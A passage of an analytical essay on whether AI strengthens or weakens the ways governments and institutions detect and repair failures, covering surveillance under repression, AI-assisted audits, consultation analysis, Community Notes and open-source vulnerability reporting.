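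Suppose 400 of a town's 1,000 residents dislike a new policy. When fear is mild, half of them say so, and the ruler hears 200 complaints. After a wave of arrests, only one in ten speaks, and the ruler hears 40. Complaints have fallen by 80% although nobody has changed their mind. An AI system that read every message in town correctly would still report that 4% of residents were unhappy. The ruler could multiply that figure by ten to correct it, but only if he knew what share of the policy's critics were keeping quiet, and that share changes with each arrest.

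The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in a 2018 essay in *The Atlantic* that dictatorships used to fail partly because no central office could process enough information, and that AI might turn this weakness into an advantage. Monitoring data on electricity use, hospital visits and unpaid loans can also reveal hardship that nobody dares to mention. Rulers can use such data to bypass lying officials, which China's leaders could not do in 1959.

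In *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that a ruler's AI system learns from data that fear and censorship have already distorted. It returns those distortions to the ruler as apparently objective findings, the ruler acts on them, and the results become new data. In democracies, elections, courts and newspapers can interrupt this loop from outside, though the three writers warn that AI may damage those institutions too. The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this argument on Chinese social media and reported that AI censorship became less accurate as repression increased, because people who censored themselves left it less data to learn from.

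Both sides are probably right about different kinds of information. Monitoring should work fairly well for physical facts, such as whether a district has run out of medicine, as long as officials can't tamper with the sensors. It should be worse at revealing what people blame for the shortage or what they would prefer, because they have to volunteer that. Some governments seem to understand this. In 2013, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that Chinese censors left many harsh criticisms of officials online and mainly removed posts that might lead people to act together.

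A ruler can also use AI to stay in power without understanding the people they rule. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later protests. Facial recognition can identify protesters, but it doesn't show whether their complaints are justified. Protest is itself a feedback signal, and sometimes the only one left. In late November 2022, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against the country's strict COVID-19 controls, and the government dropped most of them within weeks. The spread of the virus and the cost to the economy were also reasons to drop the controls, but the government would have had one fewer reason if surveillance had prevented the protests.

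### Failures that no figure would show

Website traffic measures readership, which can change separately from the amount of reporting. A newspaper can lose half its readers without losing any reporting if those readers came for recipes and celebrity news, and it can keep its audience after dismissing its only court reporter. The press freedom index is a better indicator because it measures the danger reporters face. It can still mislead, because a government may arrest fewer critics after frightening them into silence. The questionnaire corrects some of this error if the specialists are willing to answer frankly.

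Neither measure shows how many failures go unreported. The method ecologists use to count fish they can't see could be adapted to estimate this number. Suppose that in one year reporters expose 40 failures in public services, auditors working separately find 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The reporters caught 20 of the auditors' 50, or 40%. If they caught the same share of all failures, there were about 100. The two lists together contain 70, so both groups missed about 30.

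Suppose newspapers close and reporters expose only 20 failures the next year. If auditors still find 50, and 10 failures are on both lists, the estimated total is still 100, but the number missed by both groups has risen to 40. If services had improved instead, auditors would also have found fewer failures. If they had found 25, with 10 still on both lists, the estimate would have dropped to 50. Reporters would have exposed 20 failures in either case, so their count alone can't show whether services improved or reporting weakened.

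The method depends on the two groups searching independently. If auditors looked into whatever the newspapers had printed, all 40 of the reporters' cases would be on the auditors' list, and the estimate would be 50 failures with none hidden. The same would happen if reporters and auditors both used the same AI system to decide where to look.

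## Trials in which AI made failures easier to find

Reporters and auditors miss some failures because they can read only a fraction of the records. Software can read all of them, and in several trials it found harms that no official count included. In other trials, AI helped officials read what the public had written, or it persuaded people to give up false beliefs.

### Harms missing from the record

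Brick kilns cause much of Bangladesh's air pollution, and the law bars them from operating near schools. In a 2021 *PNAS* study, Jihyeon Lee and colleagues trained an image-recognition model to find kilns in satellite photographs of the whole country. They found that 77% of kilns stood within a kilometre of a school, and that more than 18 million people lived within a kilometre of a kiln. Detecting that the rule was failing required a national count, because villagers could see only the violations near them.

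Journalists have used machine learning to find misclassified cases in official records. In 2015 the *Los Angeles Times* trained a program to recognise serious assaults from the wording of police reports. The newspaper estimated that over eight years the police had filed about 14,000 serious assaults as minor ones, which made the city look safer than it was. The police department's inspector general later found misfiling on a larger scale. In 2018 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists applied machine learning to American reports about medical devices and identified more than 2,100 deaths recorded as malfunctions or injuries.

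AI can also help reporters search leaks. For the consortium's Mauritius Leaks investigation in 2019, the news site Quartz built a tool that searched about 200,000 files for documents similar to one that reporters had found interesting. This probably saved a lot of time, but no second team searched by hand, so it's hard to know what reporters would have missed without the tool.

Outsiders ran all these searches, so the institutions at fault could not quietly drop the results. But the outsiders still needed satellite images, public records or leaked material to search.

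### Reading every consultation response

Governments have mostly used AI to read what the public sends them. The British government's tool, Consult, suggests a list of themes from the responses to a consultation. Officials edit the list, and a language model then tags each response with the themes it mentions.

Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a test on a consultation about disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. The evaluators measured agreement on tags with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and unnecessary tags. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other.

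Those figures probably overstate the tool's performance, because reviewers saw its tags before choosing their own and spent a median of 19 seconds on each response. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that the department's similar tool scored 0.93 when people corrected its tags, but 0.75 when they worked without seeing them. The two tests used different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

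Consult's two scores also come from different phases of the trial, and policy experts gave feedback on the themes between the phases. On responses from a campaign website, Consult scored 0.42 to 0.46 against reviewers in the first phase, slightly below the reviewers' agreement with each other, and 0.86 in the second. Because scores can change this much between phases, it isn't safe to compare a score from one with a score from the other. Consult may well be as consistent as a human coder, but the trial doesn't show that it is better.

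The tool's clearest advantage is that it processes every response. The transport department's guidance for manual analysis recommends drawing up the list of themes from 100 to 200 responses. If 50 of 100,000 people mentioned the same unexpected harm, a random sample of 200 responses would have less than a 10% chance of including any of theirs.

An AI tool can still miss what matters in a response it reads. Working alone, the transport tool found about 75% of the themes that human analysts had found. In the benefits trial, reviewers marked 4.5% of responses as making a point that fitted none of the listed themes. They also added almost three times as many tags as they removed, so Consult's usual mistake was to leave out a tag. The evaluators checked whether such mistakes changed the ranking of themes, but they excluded themes that appeared in under 5% of responses, which is where an unexpected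 harm would probably first appear.

The savings are large. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. In the same account, the government emphasizes that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. But Consult had two chances to match, while the groups had only one. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison and show a smaller gap, with Consult scoring 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups and the groups scoring 0.74 against each other.

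### Correcting false beliefs

A report of harm achieves little if people believe a false account instead. On the social network X, users can propose a note correcting a misleading post, and X displays the note if enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found in 2025 that reposts fell by almost half once a note appeared, but many posts had already spread widely by then, so faster notes should limit the spread more.

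X began accepting Community Notes drafted by bots in June 2025. In February 2026 it added notes that its own model, Grok, drafts and then revises in response to users' suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), written by the bot system's developers, reports that AI drafts made notes faster and increased the number that raters found helpful. People still decide which notes appear. But *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) cites a report that eight bots write half of all notes, so errors on subjects those bots overlook could go uncorrected more often.

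*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports two experiments on theories that had just begun to spread, one on theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and one on theories about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Participants described a theory they believed, and some then discussed it with an AI that argued against it. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief among those who did ended up about 7 points lower than among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated, and about 6 points lower than among people who had read a list of facts. In the Kirk experiment, the conversation did not reduce support for political violence, which was already low.

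*Just the Facts* (2026) raises a problem with the original experiments of this kind, in which people explained their evidence before rating their belief. Explaining a belief can expose gaps in it, so the measured change may depend on when people rate the belief. Comparison with a control group that also explains its beliefs avoids most of this problem.

In the Kirk experiment, the conversation with AI also raised trust in the official explanation, which is a benefit when officials are right. But in July 2015, a Michigan official told people worried about Flint's water to relax, and an AI relying on the state's figures could have talked residents out of a correct suspicion.

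### The Habermas Machine

People who agree that a policy is failing may still disagree about what to do next. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues reported in *Science* on trials of the "Habermas Machine", a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of small groups in Britain each privately wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted several possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose one with broad predicted support. Members criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

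Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and groups moved closer to agreement. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that AI outperforms a professional. Group members never spoke to one another, and the system did not check whether their claims were true.

The system may be less useful for detecting mistakes than for finding compromises. If four members of a group are satisfied with a service and the fifth has found a serious fault, the fifth member's opinion matters most, but a statement written to please everyone might soften it. The trials are somewhat reassuring, because revised statements took account of minority criticism. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues describe an alternative in which AI writes a set of statements that represent the range of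 views in a group. They warn that AI summaries can otherwise omit essential details.

Local governments have since tried related methods. In early 2025, about 7,900 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed ideas for the area's future and voted on each other's, and AI summarised the results. The exercise found many ideas that were popular among the people who chose to take part, but it did not measure support among anyone else.

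| What AI did | Step of the correction chain it helped | Who controlled the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Found illegally placed kilns | Recording | University researchers |
| Found misfiled assaults and deaths | Recording | Journalists |
| Sorted consultation responses | Reporting | The government being criticised |
| Drafted notes on misleading posts | Believing | X and outside bot developers, with users rating the notes |
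| Argued against conspiracy theories | Believing | Researchers |
| Drafted group statements | Agreeing how to act | Google DeepMind |

### When the institution runs its own tool

People were criticising the department's benefit reforms, and the department itself chose the consultation questions, approved the list of themes and controlled the responses. It did not ask for views on its plan to tighten eligibility for the personal independence payment, a major disability benefit, and even an accurate tool can't recover answers to a question that wasn't asked. The campaign website did ask people what losing the payment would mean for them.

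This doesn't mean the department manipulated anything. Consult's code is public, and the evaluators found that Consult worked equally well on responses from people with and without a disability. But outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the responses. If the department released them with personal details removed, a disability charity could draw up its own list of themes and check whether the official summary had left out something important.

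Robodebt shows why independent analysis matters. The department had little reason to look for the pattern in the tribunal's unpublished rulings, but a welfare charity able to search them would probably have publicised it.

### When detection outruns repair

Satellites have made some kinds of harm much easier to detect, but detection doesn't ensure that anyone fixes them. The United Nations Environment Programme uses satellites and machine learning to spot large leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, and alerts the governments and companies responsible. In 2024 it reported that it had sent 1,200 alerts over two years and received responses to about 1% of them. A year later the response rate had risen to 12%. One alert helped end a leak in Algeria that had lasted since at least 1999.

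Forest alerts have also had uneven results. A 2021 study by Fanny Moffette and colleagues covered 22 tropical countries where people could subscribe to satellite warnings of tree loss. They found that subscriptions reduced the probability of deforestation by 18% in Africa but had no detectable effect in Asia or South America.

Open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse, provides unusually detailed counts of what happens after detection. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses them to search such software for security flaws. It reports confirmed flaws to *maintainers*, the people who look after each project and who are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals:

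| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had thus fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a lower count from a review by the security company VulnCheck. It found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that maintainers had been told about, which would put the share at about 4%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to different definitions of "fixed". The total of 629 includes every fix that maintainers have released, but the ledger marks only 217 of those flaws as "fixed".

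The trend also depends on the measure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) stresses that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in the two months to November, while Anthropic found almost 12,000 more possible flaws. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) quotes 421 fixes for early September on Anthropic's broader measure, and that total later rose by 208. Both companies have an interest in the argument, since Anthropic sells the models and VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Many of the reports were recent, so maintainers will probably fix more of them, but on either measure far more possible flaws have been found than fixed.

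Checking the findings takes much of the effort. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company is "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate what its models find. Outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but that rate includes flaws someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers were unlikely to fix. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical in severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same findings that high. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic by early November. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine.

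Repairs seem to go faster when the finder has already checked the report or the software's owner has paid staff. KIberblick runs its own small AI-assisted search for flaws, verifies each one before reporting it, and says that projects have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that used Anthropic's model on its own products, shipped more than five times its usual number of patches in one release, according to Anthropic. Both results come from companies reporting on their own work, and neither is a controlled comparison.

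Policy failures are likely to be harder to fix than software flaws. A software maintainer usually wants the program to be secure and can often fix a flaw by changing a few lines of code. But moving a brick kiln costs its owner money, and a minister who admits that a benefits scheme is unlawful can lose their job.

### Keeping criticism alive among AI agents

If people can't check findings fast enough, institutions may hand some of the checking to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. These agents could repeat each other's mistakes or defer to them. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) proposes rules to prevent this, using scientific publishing as his main example.

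Under his proposals, a journal run by AI agents would choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models. Each reviewer would record a judgement before seeing the others'. Anyone submitting a paper would need credits earned by reviewing other work, so a surge in submissions would also produce more reviews. The journal would treat publication as provisional, reward agents for finding errors, and link each correction to later papers that had relied on the mistake. Authors could appeal to an independent reviewer, and people would keep authority over the journal's aims and the risks it could take.

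An agency could adapt several of these rules. If it used one AI system to assess benefit claims, it could have another developer's system re-examine a sample without access to the first system's answers. After correcting an error, the agency could review every decision based on the same error. Models from different developers still make many of the same mistakes, so people would have to do some of the reviewing.

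Törnberg acknowledges that credits could encourage superficial reviews or collusion, and that rules designed for people may not work on agents that operators can copy or replace. His proposals are plausible but untested. He suggests testing them by giving identical groups of agents different rules and comparing the results. He has also described a journal, MoltJournal, that puts five of his seven principles into practice.

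### When the gains reach the public

In the earlier waiting-time example, the benefit of stronger channels depends on whether the government repairs the failures it traces. If AI turned the weakened channels into strong ones, the average wait would fall from 12.5 years to about three. But suppose the extra reports, many of them false or trivial, created a backlog that cut the government's chance of fixing a traced failure from 0.5 to 0.1. The average wait would then be almost 16 years, longer than before AI arrived.

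The public therefore benefits from better detection only if someone checks the findings before passing them on and the body that receives them has enough staff and money to respond. Governments could pay for this with part of what they save by automating the reading. The transport department estimates that its tool could save £1.5 million to £4 million a year, but if the government cuts the budget by that amount, officials will learn about more problems without being able to fix more.

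Institutions that would rather not know about their failures also need outside pressure. Journalists, auditors and campaigners must be able to obtain the records, run their own tools and publish what they find without punishment. They also need a way to force a reply. A court can order one, and voters can punish a government for ignoring a problem, but only if they hear about it.

Software security uses deadlines after which the finder of a flaw publishes it, whether or not anyone has fixed it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027. An auditor could treat policy failures the same way, by sending the evidence to the department responsible and publishing it a month later with any reply. Anthropic's experience also shows that a deadline needs enforcing.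 By November 2026, the company had still not published some serious flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier.
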